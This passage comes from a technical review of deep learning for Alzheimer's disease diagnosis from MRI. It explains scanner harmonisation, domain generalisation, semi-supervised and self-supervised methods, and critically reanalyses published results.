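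These groups may reflect differences between the people as well as the scanners, because 12% of the AIBL sample had AD, compared with 30% of the OASIS-3 sample. A t-SNE map also doesn't measure how strong the signal is, and a network can carry information about the cohort without using it for the diagnosis.

### Statistical harmonisation with ComBat

The oldest of the common remedies corrects the data before training. ComBat, which statisticians developed for gene measurements, assumes that each site shifts and stretches every measurement in its own way. For measurement v (the volume of the hippocampus, say) in person j at site i, the model is

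y_ijv = α_v + x_ij β_v + γ_iv + δ_iv ε_ijv

Here α is the overall average, x holds the person's characteristics, such as age and sex, and β gives their effects. The site's shift is γ and its stretch is δ, and ε is the remaining variation between people. ComBat estimates all of these. It also pulls each site's γ and δ towards the site's average across all measurements, which steadies the estimates when a site has few people. Then it removes the site's part:

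harmonised y_ijv = (y_ijv − α_v − x_ij β_v − γ_iv) / δ_iv + α_v + x_ij β_v

For example, suppose a person's hippocampus measures 3,000 mm³ and the average for similar people is 3,400 mm³. The site's measurements are 100 mm³ too low and spread 1.5 times too widely. The person is 400 mm³ below average, and 100 of that comes from the site's low readings. Dividing the other 300 by 1.5 gives 200, so the harmonised volume is 200 below the average, or 3,200 mm³.

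The method can remove the effects of disease when site and diagnosis are linked. In the two-scanner example, suppose AD reduces the hippocampus by 1,000 mm³ and the scanners measure identically. The average on scanner A is still 600 mm³ lower than on the other scanner, because more of the people there are ill. If x does not include the diagnosis, ComBat treats this difference as a scanner effect and removes it, along with much of the disease signal.

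Including the diagnosis in x solves that problem in the training data but can cause leakage in the test data. In the numerical example, removing the site's shift left the person 300 mm³ below the average for similar people, and dividing by 1.5 reduced that gap to 200 mm³. If "similar" includes having the same diagnosis, the program needs the test person's diagnosis to make this correction, which moves the measurement towards the average for that diagnosis. The classifier then receives a measurement that already contains information about the diagnosis it is supposed to predict.

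A milder leak occurs without any labels, when the developer estimates site effects from the training and test people together. Huang and colleagues count data preparation that uses statistics from the full dataset as leakage. The sound procedure is to estimate all the correction's parameters from the training people alone and apply them unchanged to the test people. This is impossible for a hospital absent from the training data, because its site effects, γ and δ, are unknown. Estimating them requires scans from that hospital, and if the patients' diagnoses are unknown, a different mix of patients can again look like a scanner effect.

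ComBat also corrects each measurement separately, so a network trained on whole images may still identify a site from the way neighbouring voxels vary together. Glocker and colleagues found that the harmonisation methods of the time did not remove scanner effects from their data.

### Removing the site during training

Another approach is to make the network itself discard information about the site. In adversarial training, an encoder turns each scan into a list of features, and two smaller networks read that list. One predicts the diagnosis, and the other, called the discriminator, predicts the site. Training alternates between two steps:

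1. The discriminator's weights change so that it predicts the site better.
2. The encoder's weights change so that the diagnosis becomes easier to predict and the site harder. In symbols, the encoder minimises L_diagnosis − λ L_site, where each L is a prediction error and λ sets how much the site counts.

If training succeeds, the discriminator does no better than chance and the features still predict the diagnosis. Huang and colleagues warn that such training can be unstable and can remove signs of disease when site and diagnosis are correlated. In the two-scanner example, a feature that predicts the diagnosis perfectly also predicts the scanner with 80% accuracy, because 80 of the 100 patients were on scanner A. The encoder can bring the discriminator down to 50% only by destroying that feature.

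Giving more weight to the rarer combinations of scanner and diagnosis removes the association between the two. If each healthy person on scanner A and each patient on scanner B counts four times, the scanner no longer predicts the diagnosis. Weighting also reduces precision, because the 200 weighted people provide about as much information as 128 unweighted ones. It cannot help at a site that scanned only patients.

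A simpler alternative to the discriminator penalizes any difference between the average features of two cohorts. This can distort what the network learns when one cohort has a larger share of patients than the other, because their average features should then differ.

Developers often apply these methods to unlabelled scans from the hospital where they plan to use the classifier. This is domain adaptation, which Huang and colleagues define as any method that uses information from the new setting during development. It may help a hospital that can provide scans in advance, but a test there is no longer external validation. The developer should keep some of the hospital's patients out of the adaptation and test on them.

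### Training for cohorts never seen

Domain generalisation uses no data from the new setting. The developer varies the training scans or constrains the network in the hope that it will depend less on details that change between cohorts.

In an early attempt with ADNI scans, Kuijs and colleagues added tiny disturbances calculated to mislead the network and penalised it if these changed its heatmap. A 2D network trained this way on 3-tesla scans had an accuracy of 0.77 on 1.5-tesla scans, compared with 0.74 when trained with the disturbances but without the penalty. They call the work preliminary. The 0.77 came from the best of several penalty strengths, and all the scans followed ADNI's standardised protocol.

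Overlapping teams developed three later methods that share a design. For each method, they trained a 3D network on one scan from each of 4,647 people in NACC, then tested it unchanged on other cohorts. The networks started from weights that another team had obtained with chest CT scans.

In *Disease‐driven domain generalization for neuroimaging‐based assessment of Alzheimer's disease*, Lteif, Sreerama and colleagues (2024) used one network to guide another's attention. They first trained an ordinary network to separate CN, MCI and AD, and calculated how much each voxel contributed to its correct answers. They averaged these contributions into one map for each diagnosis, then trained a second network with an added penalty for attention to regions outside the map. Because the maps come from the first network rather than from knowledge of the disease, any shortcut it used could pass to the second.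 Lteif and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the maps is limited by that of the first network.

The morphology-driven method from 2025 separates AD from everyone else, including people with MCI. During training, it makes an eroded copy of each AD scan and a dilated copy of each non-AD scan. Erosion replaces each voxel with roughly the lowest value among its neighbours, which shrinks bright structures, while dilation uses the highest value, which enlarges them. The network learns how strongly to apply both operations. An additional error term, the supervised contrastive loss, pulls together the features of scans with the same diagnosis and pushes the others apart. The aim is to show the network more anatomical variety within each diagnosis.

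Batool, Lteif and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order domain generalization in magnetic resonance-based assessment of Alzheimer's disease*, extended an existing method called MixStyle, which treats the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of a network's internal features as the "style" of a scan. MixStyle blends these values between two training scans and gives the first scan the blended style:

x_mixed = σ_mix × (x − μ)/σ + μ_mix

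The network then trains on the same brain in many styles. Batool and colleagues found that the distribution of feature values differs between cohorts in skewness, which measures how lopsided it is, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are. They therefore added a term based on skewness, and a second version also used kurtosis.

The table compares the macro-F1 of each method with that of a plain network on the new cohorts. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, and macro-F1 is the average F1 across the diagnoses.

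| Method | New cohort | Plain network | With method | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-guided, three diagnoses | ADNI | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.00 (not reported) |
| | AIBL | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.04 (not reported) |
| | Framingham | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.01 (not reported) |
| Morphology-driven, AD against the rest | ADNI | 0.611 | 0.699 | 0.088 (0.070 to 0.106) |
| | AIBL | 0.643 | 0.674 | 0.031 (−0.005 to 0.072) |
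| | OASIS-3 | 0.677 | 0.717 | 0.040 (0.010 to 0.070) |
| Higher-order with skewness, three diagnoses | ADNI | 0.487 | 0.513 | 0.027 (0.005 to 0.049) |
| | AIBL | 0.557 | 0.609 | 0.053 (0.012 to 0.093) |
| | OASIS-3 | 0.505 | 0.539 | 0.034 (0.004 to 0.063) |

The attention-guided method shows no clear gain. Average accuracy on the three new cohorts was 55.1% with it and 52.3% without it, but the standard deviation across training runs was 2.9 points for both networks. Most of the gain came from AIBL, where accuracy rose from 66.1% to 73.4%, but labelling everyone there healthy would have scored 72.6%. On ADNI, the attention-guided network scored 42.9%, while labelling everyone as having MCI would have scored 53.3%. Its macro-F1 shows that it had learned something about the diagnoses, but far too little to be useful.

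The morphology-driven method has the largest gain over a plain network, on ADNI. Its gains on ADNI and OASIS-3 remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gain on AIBL does not. Its gains over the strongest competing method were 0.017, 0.046 and 0.003, and all three intervals include zero. The abstract reports an average lead of five percentage points over that competitor, but this comes from a single training run. The average lead over five runs was about two points. The method also performed better in the single run than in the five-run average on every cohort, by seven points on AIBL.

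In the single run, specificity on ADNI rose from 64% to 84% while sensitivity hardly changed, so the network got better at telling the groups apart. On OASIS-3, specificity rose by 17 points but sensitivity fell by 11, so moving the cut-off might have produced part of that gain. The benefit also depended on the training cohort, because when the team trained on AIBL instead of NACC, macro-F1 was slightly lower than the plain network's on all three other cohorts.

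Over ten runs, the higher-order method with skewness gave gains over the plain network that were significant after correction on ADNI and AIBL and narrowly missed significance on OASIS-3. With kurtosis added, it was not significantly better than the plain network on any cohort. The gains with skewness did not reliably carry over to distinguishing AD from everyone else, where F1 for AD rose from 0.57 to 0.61 on ADNI but fell from 0.64 to 0.58 on AIBL and from 0.68 to 0.59 on OASIS-3. The morphology paper tested what appears to be the same method, with the same settings, on AD against the rest. It scored below the plain network on all three cohorts, though only in one run.

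Higher scores do not prove that a method removed the scanner signal. All three papers show t-SNE maps in which the cohorts overlap more than before, but this overlap has the same limits as evidence as the original grouping. A better test would be to train a classifier to identify the cohort from the network's features, with and without the method, among people of similar age and diagnosis.

### The wider literature in late 2026

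A November 2026 review by Huang and colleagues covers 31 brain-imaging studies of adaptation, generalisation and related methods. Several report accuracy gains of 5 to 22 points in the new setting. One gained about 8 points by using a generative network to make scans from ADNI, AIBL and OASIS look alike. Huang and colleagues decline to rank the methods because each study compared its own method with its own baseline on its own data. Adversarial training is among the most often published approaches, which they take as a sign of interest rather than effectiveness.

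According to the review's table, only 15 of the 31 studies tested on a separate cohort. Ten tested within a single dataset, including some of the studies with nearly perfect scores, and most of the remaining six tested across scanners or phases of ADNI. Most of the 31 tried to distinguish AD from CN, and few tried to predict which people with MCI would progress.

The table marks protection against leakage as "not reported" for nearly every study. Some of these marks may be too harsh, since a single reviewer selected the studies and Lteif and colleagues got the same mark even though they used one scan per person. But for many of the other studies, a reader cannot tell whether a reported gain came from better transfer between scanners or from a faulty data split.

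## Semi-supervised training with few diagnoses and many unlabelled scans

Semi-supervised learning trains a network on a few labelled scans and many unlabelled ones together, to make up for a shortage of diagnoses. Two other methods also use unlabelled scans. Self-supervised pretraining uses them for an artificial task before bringing in the diagnoses, and domain adaptation uses them to prepare a network for a new hospital. Several Alzheimer's studies report high accuracy with semi-supervised training, but there is little evidence that the unlabelled scans produced it.

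### The training objective

Most methods minimise the sum of two errors:

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ (1/m) Σ u(xⱼ)

The first sum runs over the n labelled scans, where f(x) is the network's set of predicted probabilities, y is the diagnosis, and ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct diagnosis. The second sum runs over the m unlabelled scans. These have no diagnosis, so u has to measure something else, such as how much the output changes when the scan is altered slightly. The weight λ sets how much the unlabelled scans count. When λ is zero, training is ordinary supervised learning, and when it is very large, the network mostly fits its own predictions.

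### Three ways to use a scan without a diagnosis

Pseudo-labelling treats the network's confident predictions as if they were diagnoses:

1. The developer trains a network on the labelled scans.
2. The network gives each unlabelled scan a probability for every diagnosis.
3. The developer keeps the scans whose highest probability exceeds a threshold and labels them accordingly.
4. The network trains again on the clinicians' labels and the pseudo-labels together, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

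*Glioma Multimodal MRI Analysis System for Tumor Layered Diagnosis* (2025) describes a brain tumour system that uses a threshold of 0.95. *AssemblyNet* (2019), which outlines brain structures, trained one network on 45 labelled scans, used it to label 360 more, and then trained a second network on those from scratch. The method suits outlining better than diagnosis because each of the 45 scans had a label for every voxel, whereas a diagnostic classifier gets only one label per scan.

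Consistency training does not need to guess the diagnosis. The developer alters the same scan in two ways, a and b, for example by shifting the head or changing the contrast, and penalises any difference between the outputs:

u(x) = ‖f(a(x)) − f(b(x))‖²

The alterations must leave the signs of disease intact. If one warped the brain enough to widen the ventricles, the network would learn to ignore a real sign of AD. Consistency alone is also not enough, because a network that gives every scan the same output is perfectly consistent, and only the loss on the labelled scans penalises it for doing so.

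The mean-teacher variant compares the network, called the student, with a slowly changing copy of it, called the teacher. After each training step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

θ_teacher ← 0.99 θ_teacher + 0.01 θ_student

The teacher is in effect an average of many recent versions of the student network, so its outputs make a steadier target. *Medical Image Segmentation with 3D Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a 3D version of this method that outlines a chamber of the heart. Another method, FixMatch, combines consistency with pseudo-labels. The network labels a lightly altered scan and, if its confidence is high enough, is trained to give the same label to a heavily altered copy.

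Label propagation spreads diagnoses over a graph of similar people. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi Saatlou and Mohammadzade (2017), in *Alzheimer’s Disease Early Diagnosis Using Manifold-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*, reduced each person's scan to a list of numbers v and linked every two people with a weight that shrinks as their lists differ:

wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The algorithm then gives each person a weighted average of their neighbours' labels, restores the known diagnoses, and repeats both steps until the labels stop changing.

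Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, are linked in a chain. A has AD, D is healthy, and B and C have no diagnosis. The link between A and B has a weight of 3, and the other two links have a weight of 1. In the simplest version, B's probability of AD settles at (3 × 1 + C's probability)/4, and C's probability settles at half of B's. Solving the two equations gives 0.86 for B and 0.43 for C, so B gets the label AD and C gets the label healthy.

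### What has to be true of the unlabelled scans

Unlabelled scans can improve a classifier if they come from the same population as the labelled ones, contain the same classes and cluster by diagnosis. *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025) lists a form of the clustering condition, the smoothness assumption that points close together in feature space probably share a label. If patients and healthy people form two separate clusters, a few diagnoses are enough to label the clusters, and the unlabelled scans show where the gap between them lies.

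Scans from a new scanner or hospital break the assumption that labelled and unlabelled scans come from the same population. The network that Qiu, Joshi and colleagues trained on ADNI classified too few people as ill in AIBL and too many in Framingham. If it had been used to pseudo-label those cohorts, the labels would have contained the same errors, and the network would have been trained further on them as if they were correct.

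New scanners can also disrupt the clustering. Batool and colleagues found that a network's internal features can group scans by cohort. On a graph built from such features, a person's nearest neighbours may simply be people from the same cohort. If all the labelled people in that cohort are patients, the AD label will spread to everyone else in it.

Even when all scans come from one scanner, people without a label may differ from those with one. *Machine learning framework for early MRI-based Alzheimer's conversion prediction in MCI subjects* (Moradi, Pepe and colleagues, 2015) used 100 ADNI volunteers with MCI as unlabelled data because their outcome was unknown. Some had no diagnosis on record at three years, and others had diagnoses that changed back and forth. People who drop out may be sicker than those who stay, and those with unstable diagnoses are probably harder to classify.

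Semi-supervised training assumes that the unlabelled scans come from the same classes as the labelled ones, which is false if some of the people scanned have other dementias. A network trained on AD and CN can only assign one of those two labels. LATE shrinks the hippocampus much as AD does, so a person who has only LATE is likely to receive a confident pseudo-label of AD. Raising the confidence threshold would not remove this error, because the network is correctly detecting real atrophy.

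People with MCI make up 46% of ADNI's enrolment, so if a developer labelled some AD and CN scans and used the rest of the cohort unlabelled, about half of the unlabelled scans would belong to neither class. Atrophy in MCI scans also tends to fall between the levels seen in AD and CN scans, so they fill the gap between the two classes that the method relies on.

Some researchers have deliberately used MCI scans this way, with good results. Moradi and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Zhang and Shen in which adding people with MCI as unlabelled data raised the AUC for AD against CN from 0.946 to 0.985. In another 2011 study, Ye and colleagues trained on labelled AD and CN groups and an unlabelled MCI group, and predicted progression within 18 months with an AUC of 0.73. This can work if people who are about to progress already resemble those with AD. Semi-supervised training can therefore succeed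 even when an assumption behind it is broken, but there is no longer a reason to expect it to.

### How wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves

Suppose a developer has 100 labelled scans and a network that classifies 600 unlabelled scans with 80% accuracy. Of the 600 resulting pseudo-labels, 480 are right and 120 are wrong, so the wrong ones outnumber the 100 true labels.

Label errors would do limited harm if they were random, because random errors shrink the apparent difference between two groups without changing its direction. By a rough rule for weak signals, 600 labels with a fifth of them flipped at random carry about as much information as 600 × (1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 216 correct ones.

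A network's errors are not random, however. If 300 of the 600 people are patients and the network has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, it misses 90 patients and flags 30 healthy people, for a total of 120 errors. The missed patients are mostly those with little atrophy. About 15 of the 50 labelled patients would also have little atrophy. In the next round of training, the network therefore receives about 90 scans of mildly affected patients labelled healthy and only about 15 labelled AD.

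The weight λ can reduce this effect. With λ at 1, the formula above averages each group separately, so a pseudo-label counts a sixth as much as a clinician's label. The 90 wrong labels together then carry the same weight as the 15 correct ones, and a larger λ gives them more.

The network can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Suppose the confidence threshold is 60% and the network gives a patient with Alzheimer's a 70% probability of being healthy. The scan is then pseudo-labelled "healthy", and training lowers the cross-entropy by raising that probability, perhaps to 97%. If the same happens to most scans, average confidence rises, more scans pass the threshold and the loss on unlabelled scans falls, while accuracy stays at 80%. These changes look like progress, but all three are measured without true diagnoses.

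A threshold of 0.95 would have kept that patient out of the first round. But it tends to select scans with advanced atrophy or none. The network can already classify these, so it learns little from them about the cases in between.

The developer can detect the problem only by checking the network on people with known diagnoses, and in this setting there are few of them. If the developer holds back 20 of the 100 labelled people and the network classifies 16 correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 58% to 92%, which is too wide to choose a threshold or a value of λ with any confidence.

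### Studies on 3D scans

Few studies besides the two above have applied these methods to structural 3D scans for AD or MCI. One, *Weakly Supervised Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis Using MRI and Clinical Data* (Xiao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), trained a network on pseudo-labels derived from a memory test. Another, *Tensorizing GAN with High-Order Pooling for Alzheimer's Disease Assessment* (Yu, Lei and colleagues, 2020), used a generative adversarial network, in which networks train against each other.

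| Study and task | Labels | Unlabelled scans | Baseline | External test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, AD against CN | About 250 ADNI people, with the diagnosis mixed into each pseudo-label | None beyond these | Supervised networks and simpler classifiers | AIBL, Framingham, NACC |
| Yu and colleagues, pairs of AD, MCI and CN | 300 or more in the main example | Other ADNI scans | Supervised 3D network; two other semi-supervised networks | None |
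| Khajehnejad and colleagues, very mild to mild AD against CN | 25 people from OASIS | The 73 people in the test set | Published results of other studies | None |
| Moradi and colleagues, stable against progressive MCI | 264 ADNI people with a known outcome | 100 ADNI people without one | Support vector machine | None |

Xiao and colleagues first trained a small classifier on age, sex and the Mini-Mental State Examination score. They used its predictions as pseudo-labels to train a 3D network adapted from the one by Qiu, Joshi and colleagues. After each round, they made new pseudo-labels by blending 80% of the network's predicted probability with 20% of the true diagnosis. This corrects a wrong prediction only if the network gave the wrong diagnosis a probability below 62.5%. But the blending needs a diagnosis for every training scan, so the experiment does not show that the method needs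 fewer diagnoses. The first pseudo-labels were probably also very accurate, since the examination score helped to define ADNI's groups.

Xiao and colleagues' semi-supervised network had higher balanced accuracy on all four datasets than the scan-only network by Qiu, Joshi and colleagues, which was trained on diagnoses. Averaged over five rounds, its sensitivities and specificities imply a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on held-back ADNI participants (against 0.83), 0.86 on AIBL (against 0.76), 0.82 on Framingham (against 0.81) and 0.84 on NACC (against 0.81). However, Xiao and colleagues report an AUC of 0.808 on ADNI, against 0.85 for supervised training. The ADNI percentages are consistent with a test set of only 36 patients and 44 controls, so chance could explain a difference in either direction. Their headline F1 of 85.3% is the best of the five rounds on that test set. The fourth round,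 which they recommend using, scored 83.1%.

Patel and Mihailescu (2024), in *Reducing Labeling Costs in Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, tested more directly whether fewer labels are enough, using a 3D network and 30% of the annotations. They also tried active learning, in which the program selects scans for a specialist to label next. Selecting the scans the network was least certain about matched a conventional supervised baseline, and combining active and semi-supervised learning beat it. More labels should not make a well-tuned network worse, so part of that improvement may reflect how they trained the baseline. Results also depended strongly on which scans were labelled at the start.

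The design by Yu and colleagues has three networks. A generator makes artificial scans for a given diagnosis, a classifier assigns diagnoses to unlabelled scans, and a discriminator learns to distinguish these scan-diagnosis pairs from real scans with real diagnoses. The classifier is trained to assign diagnoses that the discriminator classifies as real. The best of 21 settings had an AUC of 0.96 for AD against CN, but the lowest AUC was 0.45, and four settings gave exactly 0.50. Each setting was scored on about 50 scans.

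The study also compared the chosen version with an ordinary 3D network at several numbers of labels, and the chosen version usually did better. But it had two components that the ordinary network lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the unlabelled scans. Labels were also not scarce, since the study's example of a small number for AD against MCI was 300 out of roughly 414 training scans.

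Khajehnejad and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.9% from only 25 labelled people, averaged over 40 random choices of the 25. That is far above the 72% that Sifat and colleagues reached on OASIS-1 with many more labels. The likely reason is a late split, because Khajehnejad and colleagues appear to have chosen their voxels by comparing patients with healthy people before dividing the sample.

Moradi and colleagues had the strongest practical reason to use unlabelled scans, since a label for progression takes three years to obtain. Their classifier places its boundary where there are few people, labelled or not. Using MRI alone, it had an AUC of 0.766 in cross-validation, which they report as a significant improvement over a support vector machine. Adding age and cognitive tests raised the AUC to 0.902, a much larger gain than unlabelled scans are likely to give. The study also had fewer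 unlabelled people than labelled ones. *Next generation preventive neurology* notes that this is typical of MCI research, whereas unlabelled data are plentiful in speech recognition or text classification.

*A FixMatch Framework for Alzheimer’s Disease Classification* tested FixMatch on ADNI, but with functional MRI images, which track brain activity. It describes its first results, with 10% of the images labelled, as modest.

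### MATCH-AD and the people it was scored on

Moayedikia and Fin (2025) make the largest claim, in *Alzheimer's Disease Brain Network Mining*. They applied their method, MATCH-AD, to data from 4,968 people in NACC, of whom 1,444 (29.1%) had a diagnostic label. They report 98.4% accuracy in the main comparison and conclude that semi-supervised learning can maintain "accuracy suitable for clinical deployment".

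MATCH-AD takes 219 numbers per person as input, rather than 3D scans. These are 190 measurements of brain regions, 6 spinal-fluid values and ratios, and 23 demographic and clinical variables. An autoencoder compresses them to 32 numbers, and label propagation then assigns each person to one of four groups: normal cognition, MCI, dementia, or impaired without meeting the criteria for MCI.

The method's high accuracy comes from scoring it on people whose diagnoses it had been given. Moayedikia and Fin gave the method different shares of the 1,444 diagnoses and reported its accuracy separately for people whose diagnoses it had received and for those whose diagnoses it had not.

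| Share of labels given | Accuracy on people whose label was given | Accuracy on the others | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.000 | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| 30% | 0.996 | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| 50% | 0.991 | 0.632 | 0.811 |
| 80% | 0.989 | 0.640 | 0.919 |
| 100% | 0.984 | nobody left | 0.984 |

The last column is the weighted average of the two before it. At 80%, for example, 0.8 × 0.989 + 0.2 × 0.640 = 0.919. Reported accuracy climbs mainly because a growing share of the people being scored have already supplied the answer. The propagation formula makes such people easy to classify:

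F ← αSF + (1 − α)Y

F holds everyone's current label probabilities, S holds the normalised links between people, and Y holds the known diagnoses. At α = 0.2, a value that Moayedikia and Fin recommend, every round adds back each labelled person's known diagnosis with a weight of 80%.

On people whose labels it did not have, MATCH-AD was about as accurate as calling everyone normal. Moayedikia and Fin's own tests of different settings contradict their claim of 98.4% accuracy on 289 held-out people. With 1,155 training labels and the standard 15 neighbours, MATCH-AD was right for 192 of the 289 (66.4%), while calling everyone normal would have been right for 182 (63%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.19 instead of the headline 0.97. They give no accuracy for the 3,524 people without a label.

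The baselines in the same study are a better test of whether unlabelled data helps, because they include two ordinary classifiers, each trained with and without pseudo-labels. With all the training labels, pseudo-labelling raised the accuracy of a support vector machine from 69.2% to 71.3%, or about six more people classified correctly, and lowered that of a random forest from 67.5% to 66.1%. Kappa rose for both. Pseudo-labelling showed little sign of helping when labels were scarce. With 5% of the labels, the support vector machine had a kappa of zero both with and without it.

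### What a fair comparison needs

The supervised baseline should have the same labels, network, image alterations and number of tuning attempts as the semi-supervised method. Otherwise a gain may come from a better design or more tuning. Diagnoses used for tuning also count towards the number of labels, so a method that trains on 50 diagnoses and uses 200 more to choose λ has used 250.

The developer should draw the labelled subset many times, train both methods on each draw and report the difference between them, because a single lucky draw can make either method look good. Khajehnejad and colleagues made 40 draws but had no supervised baseline to compare on each. The test set must also be large. If two methods classify 10% of people differently and one is truly three percentage points more accurate, a study needs about 860 test people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

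Test scans should not be among the unlabelled training scans, because a score on scans the model has trained on is weak evidence of how it will perform on new patients. A hospital that only wants to sort its existing archive could accept the overlap. *AUCp* (2026) uses two unlabelled sets of ADNI scans, each with 268 scans from patients and 385 from healthy people. A model can train with one set and be scored on both, and the difference between the scores shows how much it benefits from having seen the test scans during training.

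The classifier should be tested on a cohort that supplied none of its training scans, labelled or unlabelled. The unlabelled scans should also be realistic. Most experiments create them by hiding some of the labels in a diagnosed cohort, so the labelled and unlabelled people come from the same population and have the same diagnoses. This may not hold for a hospital archive, which includes strokes, other dementias and scans from older scanners. A convincing experiment would take its unlabelled scans from such an archive and check whether they still improve the classifier.

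## Self-supervised pretraining on large collections of brain scans

Self-supervised pretraining can use a mixed hospital archive more easily than semi-supervised training can, because the people in the archive need not belong to the classes of any diagnostic task. In the first stage, a network called an encoder trains without diagnoses on a task whose answers come from the scans themselves, such as filling in a missing piece of a brain. It learns to turn each scan into a list of numbers, called a representation. In the second stage, the developer adds a small classifier on top of the encoder and trains the classifier on scans labelled with diagnoses. The developer can keep the encoder frozen during this stage, which is called linear probing, or update its weights as well, which is called fine-tuning.

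Semi-supervised training instead uses labelled and unlabelled scans together for one task. Pretraining needs no pseudo-labels, so the encoder cannot learn from wrong ones and reinforce the errors. Developers can also reuse one encoder for many tasks, and researchers call an encoder meant for such reuse a foundation model. However, the first stage does not train the encoder to detect signs of AD, so pretraining helps only if the features that solve the artificial task also distinguish patients from healthy people.

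### Contrastive learning

In contrastive learning, the developer makes two altered copies of each scan, called views. The encoder learns to give views of the same scan similar representations and views of different scans dissimilar ones. In *Building a General SimCLR Self-Supervised Foundation Model Across Neurological Diseases*, Kaczmarek, Szeto and colleagues (2025) adapted SimCLR, a widely used version of this method, from photographs to 3D brain scans. To make a view, their program cuts out a random block, which can be as small as 30 × 40 × 40 voxels, and enlarges it to the full image size. It may also flip the block, rotate it by up to 45 degrees and change its brightness and contrast.

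A batch of N scans gives 2N views, and the network turns each view i into a list of numbers zᵢ. If view j comes from the same scan as view i, the loss for the pair is

Lᵢⱼ = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

This is the NT-Xent loss, short for normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy. Its parts work as follows:

- sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.
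- τ is the temperature. Dividing by a small τ exaggerates differences in similarity, so the views most easily confused with view i dominate the loss.
- The numerator grows with the similarity between view i and its twin.
- The denominator adds up the same quantity for every view in the batch except i itself. The fraction is therefore the twin's share of the total, and it resembles the probability of picking the twin out of a line-up.
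- The minus logarithm is zero when that share is 1 and grows as the share shrinks.

Suppose a batch has two scans, with two views of each. View i has a similarity of 0.9 to its twin and of 0.3 and 0.1 to the views of the other scan. With τ = 0.5, the three exponentials are 6.05, 1.82 and 1.22, the twin's share of their sum is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. With τ = 0.1, the share is 0.997 and the loss is almost zero. Kaczmarek and colleagues used batches of 72 scans, so each view was compared with 143 others, including its twin. An encoder that gave all 143 the same similarity would have a loss of log 143, or about 5.

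To match two views of the same scan, the encoder must learn to recognise an individual head. That ability inflates a classifier's accuracy when slices of one brain appear in both the training and test sets, but it does not do so during pretraining, because the encoder is given no diagnoses to associate with each head. Some of the anatomy that distinguishes people, such as the width of the ventricles and the thickness of the cortex, is also relevant to AD. But the loss pushes two patients with AD apart just as it does a patient and a healthy person. The two views also share their scanner's noise and sharpness, so an encoder might match them on those alone. Changing the brightness and contrast of each view removes part of this shortcut. Enlarging a random block, however, hides the true size of the structures inside it, including the hippocampus.

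### Masked autoencoding

Masked autoencoding hides part of a scan and trains a network to predict it. Kaczmarek and colleagues built one of these networks for comparison. They divided each volume into 864 blocks of 25 × 16 × 16 voxels and hid 75% of them at random. The encoder received only the 216 visible blocks. It was a vision transformer, a design that relates every block to every other, whereas a CNN builds up from small neighbourhoods. A second network, the decoder, predicted the 648 hidden blocks from the encoder's output. The loss is the average squared error over the set M of hidden blocks:

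L = (1/|M|) Σᵢ∈M ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the real block and x̂ᵢ is the predicted one. The loss excludes visible blocks, so the network cannot lower it by copying them. After pretraining, the developer discards the decoder and keeps the encoder.

To fill in a hidden part of a ventricle, the network has to infer its shape from the rest of the brain. In *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models*, Yu, Lopez Escoriza and colleagues (2026; a different team from Yu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether encoders learn anatomy in this way. At several points during pretraining, they used a linear model to predict the volumes of brain structures from the encoder's output. The predictions improved as pretraining went on, although the encoder had received no measurements.

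Squared error gives little weight to fine detail, because large smooth areas make up most of the image. Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues (2026), in *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI*, added a loss term that compares the fine detail in the rebuilt and original scans. After fine-tuning, the average AUC for AD against CN on ADNI rose from 0.866 to 0.945. Most of that gain came from one of the five folds, where the AUC without the term was only 0.616. Over the other four folds, the average was 0.929 without the term and 0.945 with it. On NACC, with a single split, the AUC rose from 0.761 to 0.841. For MCI against CN, the term changed the AUC by at most 0.01 on either cohort.

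Ergün and colleagues also tested a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the representation of the hidden blocks instead of their voxels and so does not have to reproduce noise. The plain version reached an AUC of 0.759 for AD against CN on ADNI, which was worse than plain masked autoencoding. These experiments compare pretraining methods with one another, so they do not measure how much pretraining adds to ordinary supervised training.

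### Adapting an encoder to AIBL

Wen and colleagues measured that gain with an ordinary autoencoder, which reconstructs scans without any parts masked. When they initialized their whole-brain network with the autoencoder's weights, its cross-validated balanced accuracy for distinguishing AD from CN rose from 0.80 to 0.82. With 466 people, that is about nine more correct classifications, which could be due to chance.

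Kaczmarek and colleagues pretrained on a much larger and more varied collection of 44,958 T1-weighted scans from 18,759 people in 11 datasets. It includes healthy volunteers and people with dementia, Parkinson's disease and stroke. ADNI supplied 21,778 of the scans. The team kept AIBL out of pretraining and used 106 of its participants, half of them with AD, to train the classifiers. The test set had 216 healthy people and 15 with AD. The table gives the average AUC and its standard deviation over five training runs.

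| Network | Pretraining | AUC on AIBL |
|---|---|---|
| CNN (ResNet-18) | None | 0.869 ± 0.030 |
| Small vision transformer | None | 0.844 ± 0.054 |
| Small vision transformer, frozen | Masked autoencoding | 0.539 ± 0.053 |
| Small vision transformer, fine-tuned | Masked autoencoding | 0.798 ± 0.042 |
| CNN, frozen | Contrastive | 0.904 ± 0.008 |
| CNN, fine-tuned | Contrastive | 0.929 ± 0.028 |

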